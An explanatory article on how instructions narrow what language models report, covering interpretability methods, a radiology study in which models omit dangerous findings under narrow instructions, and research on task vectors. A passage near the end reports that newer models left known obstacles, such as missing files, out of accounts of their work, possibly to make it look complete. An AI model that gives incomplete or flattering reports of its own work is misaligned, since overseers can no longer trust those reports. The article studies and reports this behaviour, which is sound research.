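# How task instructions shape what a language model attends to and reports

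## What does it mean for an instruction to control what a model attends to and reports?

A large language model is a program that continues a text, one small piece at a time. People mostly use one by putting an instruction next to some material, such as a medical report or a contract, and taking the continuation as the answer. The instruction strongly affects which parts of the material appear in the answer, sometimes more than the user intended. A model given a narrow task often leaves out details it would have mentioned if asked an open question. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside these models, offers some ways to find out what happens inside the model to the details it leaves out.

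Suppose a doctor gives a model the written findings of a chest scan. The findings describe a nodule, a small round spot in the lung that may be cancer. A few lines later they mention a pneumothorax, which means that air has got in between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has collapsed. The doctor instructs the model to "provide a detailed work-up of the nodule". The answer covers the nodule's size, its margins and the follow-up it needs, but leaves out the collapsed lung, which could kill the patient the same day.

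Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, built 64 radiology scenarios on this pattern, each with a nodule and one dangerous finding that the narrow instruction did not cover. Under that instruction, the models often left out the dangerous finding, at rates that differed widely between models. When the instruction was to "report all clinically significant findings", they mentioned it almost every time. The collapsed lung is an off-task signal, meaning something present in the input that the instruction does not cover. A model's report is what it states in its output, as distinct from whatever its internal computation contains.

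### From prompt to answer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe its parts in the way interpretability researchers usually do. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward network, and each of these adds its output to the vector already there:

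x′ = x + attention(x)

x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token position has its own. The model's activations are the numbers it computes at any layer and position. Because layers only add to the residual stream, what an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

The feed-forward network works on each position by itself. Only the attention heads, of which every attention block has several, move information between positions. So if the word "pneumothorax" in line six of the findings is to affect the answer, some head has to carry something out of line six. At every position a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at each position j, and turns the scores into weights that add up to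 one:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to one. The head then takes the weighted average of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while the values and output matrix determine what information it takes.

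A causal mask limits each token to attending to itself and the tokens before it. Before the softmax, the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later token, which brings that token's weight to zero. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models multiple-choice questions about a passage, with the passage either before the question and options or after them. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, which is about the same as with no passage at all. When the passage comes last, the options cannot attend to it, and although later tokens can attend to the options, they cannot update the options' states. The gap nearly disappeared in encoder-only models, which have no causal mask. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, worked around the mask by sending the whole prompt twice, so that every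 token in the second copy could attend to all of the first. With reasoning switched off, this significantly raised accuracy in 47 of 70 pairings of model and benchmark and lowered it in none.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, and the process repeats with that token added to the end of the input. The model therefore produces its answer at the final position of the prompt and the positions of the generated tokens. Researchers can also apply the unembedding matrix to activations from a middle layer to see which tokens would score highest at that point, a method called the logit lens.

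The model has no separate input for instructions. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a conversation is still just a sequence of tokens. Software joins the messages together and puts special marker tokens between them to show who is speaking. A system prompt, the standing instruction a company or developer gives the model, is part of the same sequence and usually comes first. The markers work because the model was trained on conversations in this format, and it performs much worse with the wrong ones.

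Because of the causal mask, the instruction's position determines where it can affect the model's processing of the chest scan. If "work up the nodule" is in the system prompt, it comes before the findings and can change how the model processes them. If the doctor pastes in the findings first and types the instruction underneath, the activations at the findings' tokens are the same whatever the instruction is. The instruction can then affect only how the model uses the findings at later tokens.

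### Probes, patches, steering and ablation

The output alone cannot show what happened to the collapsed lung on the way. Researchers have four main tools for looking further in.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. For the scan, one would run the model on many sets of findings, half with a collapsed lung and half without, save the activations at some layer and position, and fit a classifier to tell the halves apart, leaving the model itself unchanged. If the probe does well on findings it was not trained on, the activations at that place contain the information in a form that a simple rule can extract. Comparing results across layers and positions shows roughly where the information is. How much probes prove is disputed, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean the model uses the information, and that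 a probe can sometimes learn the task itself instead of uncovering something in the model.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another and measures the effect on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". One runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries something about which landmark it is. It need not carry anything about English or buildings, which both prompts share. A patch traces only the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of pair determines what the experiment can trace. Tracing a collapsed lung in the findings takes two prompts with the same instruction, one with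 the collapsed lung and one without, while tracing the instruction takes the same findings under the open instruction and the narrow one.

Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Restoring an activation can leave the output unchanged even when that activation matters. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which two components must both be right before a third responds, so restoring either one alone does nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, therefore goes a little too far when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else.

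Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs. The direction v is usually the average activation over examples that have some property minus the average over examples that lack it. It is added to the residual stream with a chosen strength α, so that x becomes x + αv. If a "collapsed lung" direction makes the missing finding appear in the nodule work-up, then that direction can influence what the model reports. Showing that steering restored the model's own reading of the scan requires a further check, because strong steering towards "collapsed lung" may well produce that finding in a healthy patient's report. The same steering must therefore leave reports on scans without a pneumothorax unchanged. Directions also overlap, so steering along one can unintentionally change other things.

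Ablation removes a component or a direction from the computation to see what depends on it. The crude version sets a head's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, so researchers often substitute the component's average over many inputs. If removing a certain head makes the collapsed lung disappear from an answer to the open instruction, that answer depended on the head. If nothing changes, the head may still matter, because some models have backup heads that take over when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablation can show less than a third of a head's real effect.

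The most important distinction is between the probe and the other three. A probe shows that information is available, while an intervention can show that the model uses it. Studying an omission usually requires both, because a probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use and that leaves no trace in the answer.

### Why attention weights do not settle it

The model computes, for every attention head, a table of how much each position attends to every other. It may seem that we could simply look up how much weight the answer puts on "pneumothorax".

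Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this kind of reading on a range of language tasks. The attention weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and very different sets of weights could yield the same prediction. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero and found that the prediction often did not change, though the tokens with the most weight tended to matter more than those with the least. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that whether attention is an explanation depends on what one counts as an explanation. They also found that the alternative weights, even where one could find them reliably, did poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Attention weights are therefore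 some evidence of what the model used, but not a record of it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter worked with recurrent networks, an older design, and transformers give further reasons for caution. An attention weight shows where a head takes information from but not what it takes, so a heavily weighted token with a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. By the middle layers, the vector at the position of "pneumothorax" also mixes that word with much of the text before it. Information about the finding may also reach the answer in two steps, for example through the full stop at the end of its sentence, so the answer need not attend to the word directly.

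A token can draw a lot of attention without affecting what the model does. The clearest case is the first token. *BOS Summary* (2026) points out that later tokens attend to it again and again, although the causal mask lets it see only itself, so it holds nothing from the prompt. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, found a similar mismatch with ordinary text. They gave a small model a tool that never worked and inserted a message once the model was stuck. A kind first-person message saying that it was fine to stop drew an average attention weight of 0.43 and raised the share of runs in which the model gave up from 8% to 36%. The same words in scrambled order drew more attention, 0.55, but left the share at 8%. The experiment is enough to show that attention can have no effect, although it used one model with 4 billion parameters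 and averaged attention over all the heads in a single layer, so a particular head may have followed the behaviour better.

"Attends to" therefore has two senses that are easy to confuse. The technical sense refers to attention weights, while the everyday sense, the one that concerns the doctor, refers to what influences the answer. Determining what influences the answer requires an intervention.

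### Where the collapsed lung could get lost

There are three places where it could happen.

The model may never encode the finding. With written findings, the tokens of "pneumothorax" are in the input whatever the instruction is, but the model may not infer from them, as it normally would, that this patient has the condition and that it is an emergency. With an image, no word states the finding, so the model could fail to encode any of it. Evidence for this explanation would be a probe that detects the collapsed lung at the findings' own tokens under the open instruction but not under the narrow one. Patching the open run's activations at those tokens into the narrow run should then bring the mention back. If the instruction comes after the findings, the causal mask rules this explanation out, because those activations are identical in both runs and the patch would change nothing.

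Alternatively, the model may encode the collapsed lung, but no attention head carries it to the positions where the answer is produced. A probe would then succeed at the findings' tokens under both instructions, but at the answer positions only under the open one. Another test is to block all later tokens from attending to the sentence about the lung. The finding should disappear from the open answer, and the narrow answer should stay the same because nothing from that sentence was reaching it. Ok and Lee used both blocking and patching on their reading questions. When the passage came first, blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered accuracy by 26.8 points. When the passage came last, patching in option states from a run that had seen the passage first raised accuracy by 6.0 points. That gain is less than half of the gap between the two orders, which is fairly typical, since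 a patch can confirm that a route matters without accounting for the whole effect.

The remaining possibility is that information about the finding reaches the answer positions but the model does not report it. A probe at those positions would then detect the finding even under the narrow instruction, while the logits for "pneumothorax" or "collapsed" stayed low at every step. Strengthening the signal there, or ablating whatever suppresses it, should make the model mention the finding without any change at the findings' tokens. The probe result alone would not be enough to establish this, because later layers might not use the information the probe detects.

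These causes may well combine in real cases. If the model encodes the lung weakly, the attention heads have less information to carry to the answer positions, and the nodule's signal is more likely to override the faint signal that arrives there. A long answer also gives the model hundreds of chances to mention the lung, and it may pass over the first and the last for different reasons.

Shin favours an explanation near the output end, arguing that transformers do not have the limited attentional capacity that makes people miss things, and that the model reports the finding under the open instruction, so the fault must lie in how the instruction conditions the report. The open-instruction result shows that the model can encode a collapsed lung. But Shin's experiments record only outputs, so they don't show whether the model also encoded it in the separate run with the narrow instruction.

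## How much do models leave out when the task is narrow?

Shin measures the omission by comparing each model's answers to the same findings under the open and the narrow instruction. An answer scores 1 if it mentions the dangerous finding and 0 if it doesn't. For model m and scenario i, the inattentional gap is

gap(m, i) = R_open(m, i) − R_task(m, i)

where R_open and R_task are the two scores. A model's overall gap is the average over those scenarios where R_open is 1. If a model misses the collapsed lung even when the instruction asks for everything, the narrow instruction cannot be to blame, so Shin drops that scenario.

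Under this rule, a model that mentioned the finding at random in 80% of its answers, whatever the instruction, would still show a gap of 20%, because the average includes cases where only the open answer mentioned the finding but leaves out cases where only the narrow answer did. This hardly matters for the radiology texts, since the models mentioned nearly everything under the open instruction. It could matter more for Shin's images, but for those Shin also counted changes in both directions.

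### Nodules and ribs

Shin made the 64 radiology texts from templates, combining eight descriptions of a nodule with eight dangerous findings, such as a collapsed lung, a widened aorta or free air under the diaphragm. Each text went to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Shin calls the request for a nodule work-up the focused instruction. A strict instruction was to "report only the nodule; do not mention anything else".

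Under the focused instruction, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of the texts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned it in 53%, the highest rate of the four models. All four mentioned it about 100% of the time under the open instruction and never under the strict one. A larger model was no safer than a smaller one from the same company.

The answers were otherwise good. Shin later reran the focused texts and checked whether each answer contained a real work-up, with details such as the nodule's size and margins. GPT-4o completed the work-up in 88% of the texts and GPT-4o mini in 91%. In about 70% of the texts they completed it but left out the dangerous finding, so a hospital that tested them only on nodules would have found little wrong.

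The rerun also suggests that the first figures for the OpenAI models were too low. The two language models that judged the original answers saw only the first 1,500 characters of each, so they would have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. Judged on their full answers, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding in 19% to 20% of the texts, about twice the original rate, which still leaves a gap of about 80 points. The rerun took place three weeks later, so changes to the models may explain part of the increase. The 64 texts also share a few templates, so they vary less than 64 separately written texts would. When Shin allowed for this, the 95% interval around GPT-4o's 8% ran from 0% to 23%, and the one around Haiku's 53% ran from 33% to 73%.

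For images, Shin borrowed the design of a classic psychology experiment. Shin pasted a small translucent disc or a yellow star onto the left or right lung in 12 chest images, which made 48 pictures. One instruction was to "carefully count the pairs of ribs", and the other was to describe everything, including anything unexpected or artificial. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned the dangerous finding in the texts and the star in the images.

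| Model | Text: nodule work-up | Text: only the nodule | Text: all findings | Image: count ribs | Image: describe everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% | 0% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% | 50% | 79% |

For 21 pictures, GPT-4o reported the star when asked to describe the picture but not when asked to count ribs. The reverse never happened, so chance variation between answers is not a plausible explanation.

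The open instruction hints at the object by mentioning artificial things. Under that instruction, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time on images with nothing pasted in, but it never did so while counting ribs. Some of its success in the open condition therefore comes from a tendency to say yes. Still, every model could tell images with an object from those without one, and this tendency cannot explain why GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting.

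Two of the 12 images duplicated others, one was a labelled drawing, and one was a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Removing these did not change the direction of any comparison. A bigger limitation is that results for a yellow star may not carry over to disease. In Shin's pilot with real X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when describing an image but left it out when counting ribs. However, the judges disagreed too often about real findings for Shin to calculate a reliable rate.

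### What changes the size of the gap

The gap was smaller in a set of 36 driving scenarios, each with a car ahead and a separate hazard. When told to report the status of the car ahead, the four models mentioned the hazard in 58% to 97% of cases. Under the strict instruction, they still mentioned it in 8% to 33%. Shin attributes the smaller gap to driving hazards, such as a child entering the road, being more salient than the radiology findings. That may be right, but the driving task was also simpler than a nodule work-up, and a child in the road directly affects what a driver does about the car ahead. Because all three differences are present at once, the comparison can't show which of them explains the smaller gap.

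In another experiment, Shin started with a neutral request for a report and added up to three questions about the nodule. With no nodule question, the models mentioned the dangerous finding, a collapsed lung, every time. The open instruction in the main study explicitly asked for all significant findings, so the gap there could have reflected only the difference between asking and not asking. But these models apparently mention a collapsed lung by default, and a narrow question stops them from doing so.

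A single question brought the rate down to nearly zero. With three questions, Haiku's rate rose back to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at zero. The average answer was 189 characters long with one question, 1,046 with three and 1,770 with none, and Shin concludes that the rate depends on how broad an answer the model sets out to give. An answer of 189 characters has room for little besides the nodule. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI models still omitted the finding when their answers were longer.

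Shin also gave 24 of the radiology texts to the flagship models of three companies. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction. It often used its whole output allowance on reasoning and returned nothing, so the result covers 21 texts for the strict instruction and only nine for the focused one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned the finding in at most 9% of cases.

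Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, mentioned the finding in 83% to 96% of cases under the narrow instructions. In one answer it called the finding "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then forbade the model to mention other findings or safety caveats and told it that doing so would count as failing the task. It still mentioned the finding 96% of the time.

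Shin attributes the differences to model families, and suggests that companies differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers when they train their models. The suggestion is reasonable, but the differences follow model family only loosely. Sonnet and Haiku, which come from the same company as Opus, never mentioned the finding under the strict instruction.

### Adding a critic

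The omissions were easy for a second model to catch. Shin took GPT-4o mini's focused reports on 24 texts, all of which left out the dangerous finding, and gave each report to Claude Sonnet 4.6 along with the original description of the scan. Sonnet was told to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted, and it caught the omission in all 24 cases.

A critic that raised an alarm about every report would have scored just as well, so Shin repeated the test on 24 texts with a nodule and nothing else dangerous. Sonnet raised three false alerts. One contradicted the follow-up recommended for the nodule, and two flagged missing statements that something was normal or stable, but none reported a nonexistent emergency. Doctors who see too many unnecessary alerts begin to ignore them, so whether a rate of one in eight is acceptable depends on how many scans a hospital reads.

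The perfect recovery is less surprising than it may sound, because the critic, Sonnet, was in effect reading the findings under an open instruction, and it had already mentioned nearly every finding under that kind of instruction in the main study. The result is good evidence that a second pass is useful in practice. It is very weak evidence about GPT-4o mini, because Sonnet read the scan itself and recovered nothing from GPT-4o mini's computation.

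### Is the model only following instructions?

A doctor who asks for a nodule work-up and gets one has arguably received what they asked for. On this view, Shin's models followed their instructions, and comparing them with people who fail to notice something is misleading.

Shin replies that instructions cause the human failures too. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris (1999), people counted basketball passes in a video, and about half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Drew and colleagues (2013) put a matchbook-sized gorilla into chest scans, and 83% of the radiologists searching those scans for lung nodules did not report it, although many had looked straight at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness and take it seriously even though the observers were doing as they were told. Shin argues that following the instruction is how the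 task narrows what the observer reports, so it is not an alternative explanation to blindness.

This reply is fairly convincing for the focused instruction. "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" does not forbid anything, and a human radiologist given that request would surely mention a collapsed lung, so the exclusion comes from the model. Opus 4.8 sometimes added a warning to a perfectly good work-up, and it seems odd to call that disobedience, as we would have to if the instruction required leaving out the lung.

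The reply fails for the strict instruction. "Do not mention anything else" orders the omission, so a perfectly obedient model would score 0% even if it had clearly registered the collapsed lung. The people counting passes had no such instruction. The experimenters asked them afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, and they said no. Shin treats the strict result as the same effect at full strength, but it may well be a different effect that produces the same omission. One can still argue that a model ought to break such an instruction when a patient's life is at risk, but that argument concerns how companies should train models and does not depend on what the model attends to.

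The two cases also differ when the question comes afterwards. The model can go back to the findings, which are still in its context, while the person who missed the gorilla has only memory to rely on.

Even people are unreliable when they say they didn't notice something. In one of a series of online experiments with about 25,000 participants, a red line appeared briefly while people were judging the lengths of two other lines. More than a quarter said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. When this group was asked to guess which side the red line had been on, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Trials in the series with no extra object showed that people were reluctant to report noticing something unless they were fairly sure. So people who deny seeing an unexpected object still retain some information about it, and part of their apparent blindness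 is caution about reporting.

Shin's study cannot settle whether anything similar is true of the models, because it is purely behavioural and shows nothing about their activations.

### When leaving something out spoils the task

Obedience is a weaker explanation when the omitted information affects whether the model can do its task properly. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models that accept images about 650 requests, each with a hidden flaw. Some requests referred to an object that was missing from the picture. Others used a description that fit several objects, such as a request to put away "the computer" when the desk held more than one. In other cases the picture contradicted itself, such as a product page with one brand in the title and another in the specifications, or the plan was impossible or dangerous.

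Given only the request, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pointed out the flaw 31% of the time and GPT-4o 35%. When they were asked a yes/no question about the relevant kind of flaw, their accuracy rose to 83% and 65%. Every request was flawed, so the right answer was the same throughout each category, and a model that tended to say yes or no could score well without checking the request. This probably doesn't explain o3's result, since it scored above 95% in one category where the answer was no and in another where it was yes. GPT-4o's results are more mixed. It identified contradictions 29% of the time when asked about them and 32% when not asked, so it often left them out because it hadn't found them. To exclude such cases, Shin counts only what a model reports under the open instruction.

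Yan and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning before a final answer, and scored the two parts separately. GPT-4o mentioned the flaw in its reasoning in 40.9% of cases, but in its final answer in only 17.7%. For o3 the difference was 14.5 points, while the four open-source models showed almost none. Where the flaw appeared only in the reasoning, the model went on to answer as if the request were fine. This comes closer than any of Shin's results to showing that a model can register something and still leave it out of the answer. However, the written reasoning is itself output, and asking for it changed the models' behaviour, since they mentioned fewer flaws in their final answers than they did without it.

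A cautious system prompt raised the detection rate of o3 and GPT-4o by about 15 points. Requiring the models to ask a clarifying question first worked far better, with 95% of o3's questions and 96% of GPT-4o's relevant to the hidden flaw. Allowing a question without requiring one did little for o3, which asked only 14% of the time. However, the requirement is itself a strong hint that something is unclear. The test also included no requests without flaws, so there is no way to tell how often the models would have raised pointless doubts.

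*MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets a task that depends on a detail the question does not point to. Each of the benchmark's 2,246 items has a short story with a cue worked into it, a hypothetical question about the story, and four answer options. Each option consists of two events, one that follows from the question and one that follows from the cue, and only one option gets both right. The instructions tell the model to fit its answer to both the story and the question, so a model that ignores the cue has not followed them.

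The 21 models scored between 82% and 93% on the part that the question pointed to, but between 55% and 77% on the part that depended on the cue. Cai and colleagues count the cue as ignored in 9% to 20% of answers, depending on the model, and call this inattentional blindness. Inattentional blindness accounts for only some of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, got the cue's part wrong in 23.5% of answers but ignored the cue in 9.4%, so more than half of these errors were of some other kind, perhaps bad reasoning about a cue that the model had used.

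In MixRea, even Gemini reached only 42.8% consistency, the share of stories for which a model answers every question correctly. The figure is low partly because one wrong answer fails the whole story. Each story has about three questions, and Gemini answered 68% of all questions correctly. If its errors fell at random, it would get every question right for only about 30% of the stories. MixRea also did not test whether the models could use the same cue when asked about it directly, so it supports the fairly modest conclusion that models use information less reliably when the question does not point to it. Asking the models to reason step by step changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +2.6 points. A prompt that had them fill in the missing links between story, question and options helped more, raising accuracy by at most 5.3 points.

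The models used in all of these studies are no longer the newest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The increase appeared in two of the company's alignment tests, while on most of the others the new models scored about the same as the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the accompanying safety report, relays OpenAI's summary that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles" when reporting their work. If "known" means that the models had detected the obstacles, a failure to notice them does not explain the omissions.

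The comparison with the collapsed lung is imperfect because a model encounters a missing file during its own work and may leave it out of its report to make the work look more complete. That motive has no obvious counterpart in the nodule report. The section title "Blocker Deception" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) suggests that the company takes this possibility seriously. Instructions again had a large effect, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

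## How is the current task represented inside the model?

Shin's texts contained the same findings under every instruction, so the instruction must have changed something inside the models that led them to leave out the collapsed lung. Researchers have looked for internal representations of a task since at least 2023, starting with a simpler setting in which the prompt contains no instruction.

With in-context learning, the prompt gives a few examples and the model has to work out the task from them. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model can answer "Yellow". No word in the prompt names the task, so if the model represents the task, it must have computed that representation from the examples.

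### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses the examples into a single vector and then works from that vector alone. If S is the set of examples and x is the new item, the hypothesis is

model(S, x) = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

Here A computes the task vector θ from the examples without using x, and f applies θ to x without going back to the examples. Nothing in a transformer enforces this separation, because the attention heads at the final position can reach both the examples and the new item at every layer. Hendel and colleagues therefore enforced it themselves. For the task of naming a country's capital, their procedure works like this:

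1. Give the model some examples followed by a dummy item, such as "France → Paris, Italy → Rome, Peru →".
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer L. This is θ.
3. Start a new run on "Japan →", with no examples.
4. At layer L, overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with θ, and let the remaining layers finish.

The saved vector comes from a prompt that doesn't mention Japan, so it can't simply contain the answer. If the model now produces "Tokyo", it has taken the task from the vector and used its own knowledge of the capital. LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, named the right capital 17% of the time with neither examples nor vector, 84% with the vector and 86% with the examples. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the vector kept about 80–90% of the accuracy achieved with the examples. It did worse on some tasks, such as giving the previous letter of the alphabet,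 where LLaMA 13B scored 34% with the vector and 50% with examples.

Hendel and colleagues also showed a model examples of picking the last item of a list while inserting the vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time, and they conclude that it relies mainly on the vector. The experiment shows that the vector can override the examples, but inserting it also erases whatever the model had computed at that position, so the result is weaker evidence about how the model behaves when nothing is inserted.

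The logit lens makes some of these task vectors readable, but a vector can work without being readable in this way. The capitals vector in LLaMA 13B decoded to words such as "capital", "cities" and "administrative". In Pythia 12B, another open model, the vector for the same task decoded mostly to "the", "in", "a" and single letters, but inserting it still raised accuracy from 19% to 58%.

At about the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task. They first averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that France might go with Rome and Italy with Lima, and ran the model on these useless prompts while replacing one head's output with its saved average. A head's effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

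effect(h) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head h replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

Averaging this over tasks gives a ranking of heads. For GPT-J, which has 448 heads, Todd and colleagues took the top ten and summed their average outputs for a task to get what they call a function vector. They then added this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. With no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the much larger Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only items that the model got right when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

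The vector also worked in ordinary prose. GPT-J normally continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector added, it continued with Amsterdam. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that the vector starts a computation in later layers rather than writing the answer directly. The vector contains more than a list of likely answers. When Todd and colleagues replaced the antonym vector with one that decoded to the same top 100 words, accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

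Neither paper explained how the model builds such a vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls the mechanism poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained a vector directly to make the right answers likely, instead of extracting one. Inserted at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors reached an average accuracy of 83%, compared with 38% for Hendel's method and 37% for Todd's. The trained vectors acted largely through the value and output matrices of later attention heads.

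A trained vector can make a model do a task, but it may differ from what the model computes on its own. It may also encode only part of the task. A vector trained on one set of true-or-false questions, about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 46% on a second set of the same kind and almost nothing on other tasks. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the vector apparently conveyed the two possible answers but not how to choose between them.

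### Where a written instruction goes

The doctor gives the model an instruction and no examples. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model condenses a written instruction before it reads the material or works the instruction out as it reads. They used OLMo-2, a family of open models with versions from before and after training to follow instructions. Some tasks came in pairs that shared the same items, such as giving an animal's typical colour and saying whether it can fly.

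In one experiment, researchers gave a model an instruction followed by an animal, and saved the residual stream at the full stop that ended the instruction. They then ran the model on a prompt with only a filler token and the animal, and patched the saved state into the filler token. The right answer rose in the model's ranking, most when the state came from certain layers. Because the animal comes after the full stop, the causal mask keeps any information about it out of the saved state. The model had therefore condensed the instruction before it processed the animal.

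Patching two layers at once often helped more than the two separate patches added together:

effect(layers i and j) > effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

For the flying question, patching layers 3 and 7 together worked well in a model with 1 billion parameters, but patching either layer alone worked much less well. The main measure was the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which exaggerates gains near the top because moving from tenth to first place counts ten times as much as moving from hundredth to tenth. The logits showed the same pattern, so the measure alone can't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that a single patch makes the instruction fully available in only part of the network, and it has to be available to later tokens at several depths.

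A linear probe could nevertheless tell the instructions for different tasks apart with over 98% accuracy, across about 200 rewordings of each. Although the task can be read out linearly, the representation's effect is nonlinear because what one layer contributes depends on what is present at another. Testing one layer at a time can therefore make an important layer look useless. Yang, Cho and colleagues found that the effect of a trained vector spreads through the later layers almost linearly. This is compatible with the nonlinear effect because they examined one vector inserted at one layer, not an interaction between two layers.

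Most methods for finding the responsible heads also assume that their effects are additive. Bigoulaeva and colleagues instead replaced each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the given input. This splits the computation into separate paths from an input token to the answer, and they kept the paths that put the right answer among the top 100 tokens. The most paths usually started at the full stop at the end of the instruction. The flying instruction had a second sentence with the direction to print yes or no. For that instruction, the most paths started at the first full stop, where the task had already been fully stated.

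Mostly the same heads were active on these paths across tasks in the first two layers, but the active heads differed by task in later layers. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that shared early heads build the task representation, which selects the later heads that carry out the task. This conclusion is reasonable, but the head analysis covers only the 1-billion-parameter models. It also follows each head only to the positions it attends to most, and a position can draw a lot of attention without affecting the answer.

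### Heads that name the task

A model may represent the same task differently depending on whether instructions or examples specify it. Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that function vectors for instructions come mostly from different attention heads than those for examples. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite this result and look for heads that instructions and examples share.

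When the logit lens is applied to the output of single attention heads, some heads decode to words that describe the task, and others decode to the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 16 decodes to "cities" when the prompt is "The capital city of Japan is". It does the same when the prompt pairs England with London and Korea with Seoul as examples, then gives Japan. When the prompt asks which company makes a product, the same head decodes to "companies". For antonyms, other heads decode to "opposite" or "reverse", sometimes in Russian or Vietnamese. These heads, whose output describes the task, are called lexical task heads. Separate retrieval heads decode to the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

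The study covered 13 models and 17 simple tasks. On average, 73% of a task's lexical heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. To see whether these heads affect the answer, Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts that specified the task, scaled the averages up, and patched them into a prompt that gave only the country. This recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Outputs from prompts about a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. So these heads carry most of what the model needs for some tasks, but most of the task representation must be elsewhere for others.

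The lexical heads also help explain why some prompts fail. The wording and style of a prompt for antonyms could change accuracy by a factor of four. Failed prompts activated fewer lexical heads, and did so more weakly. Replacing these heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts repaired some of the failures, and the outputs of more retrieval heads then decoded to the right answer. Adding examples to a prompt also tended to activate the lexical heads more strongly, which may partly explain why more examples usually help.

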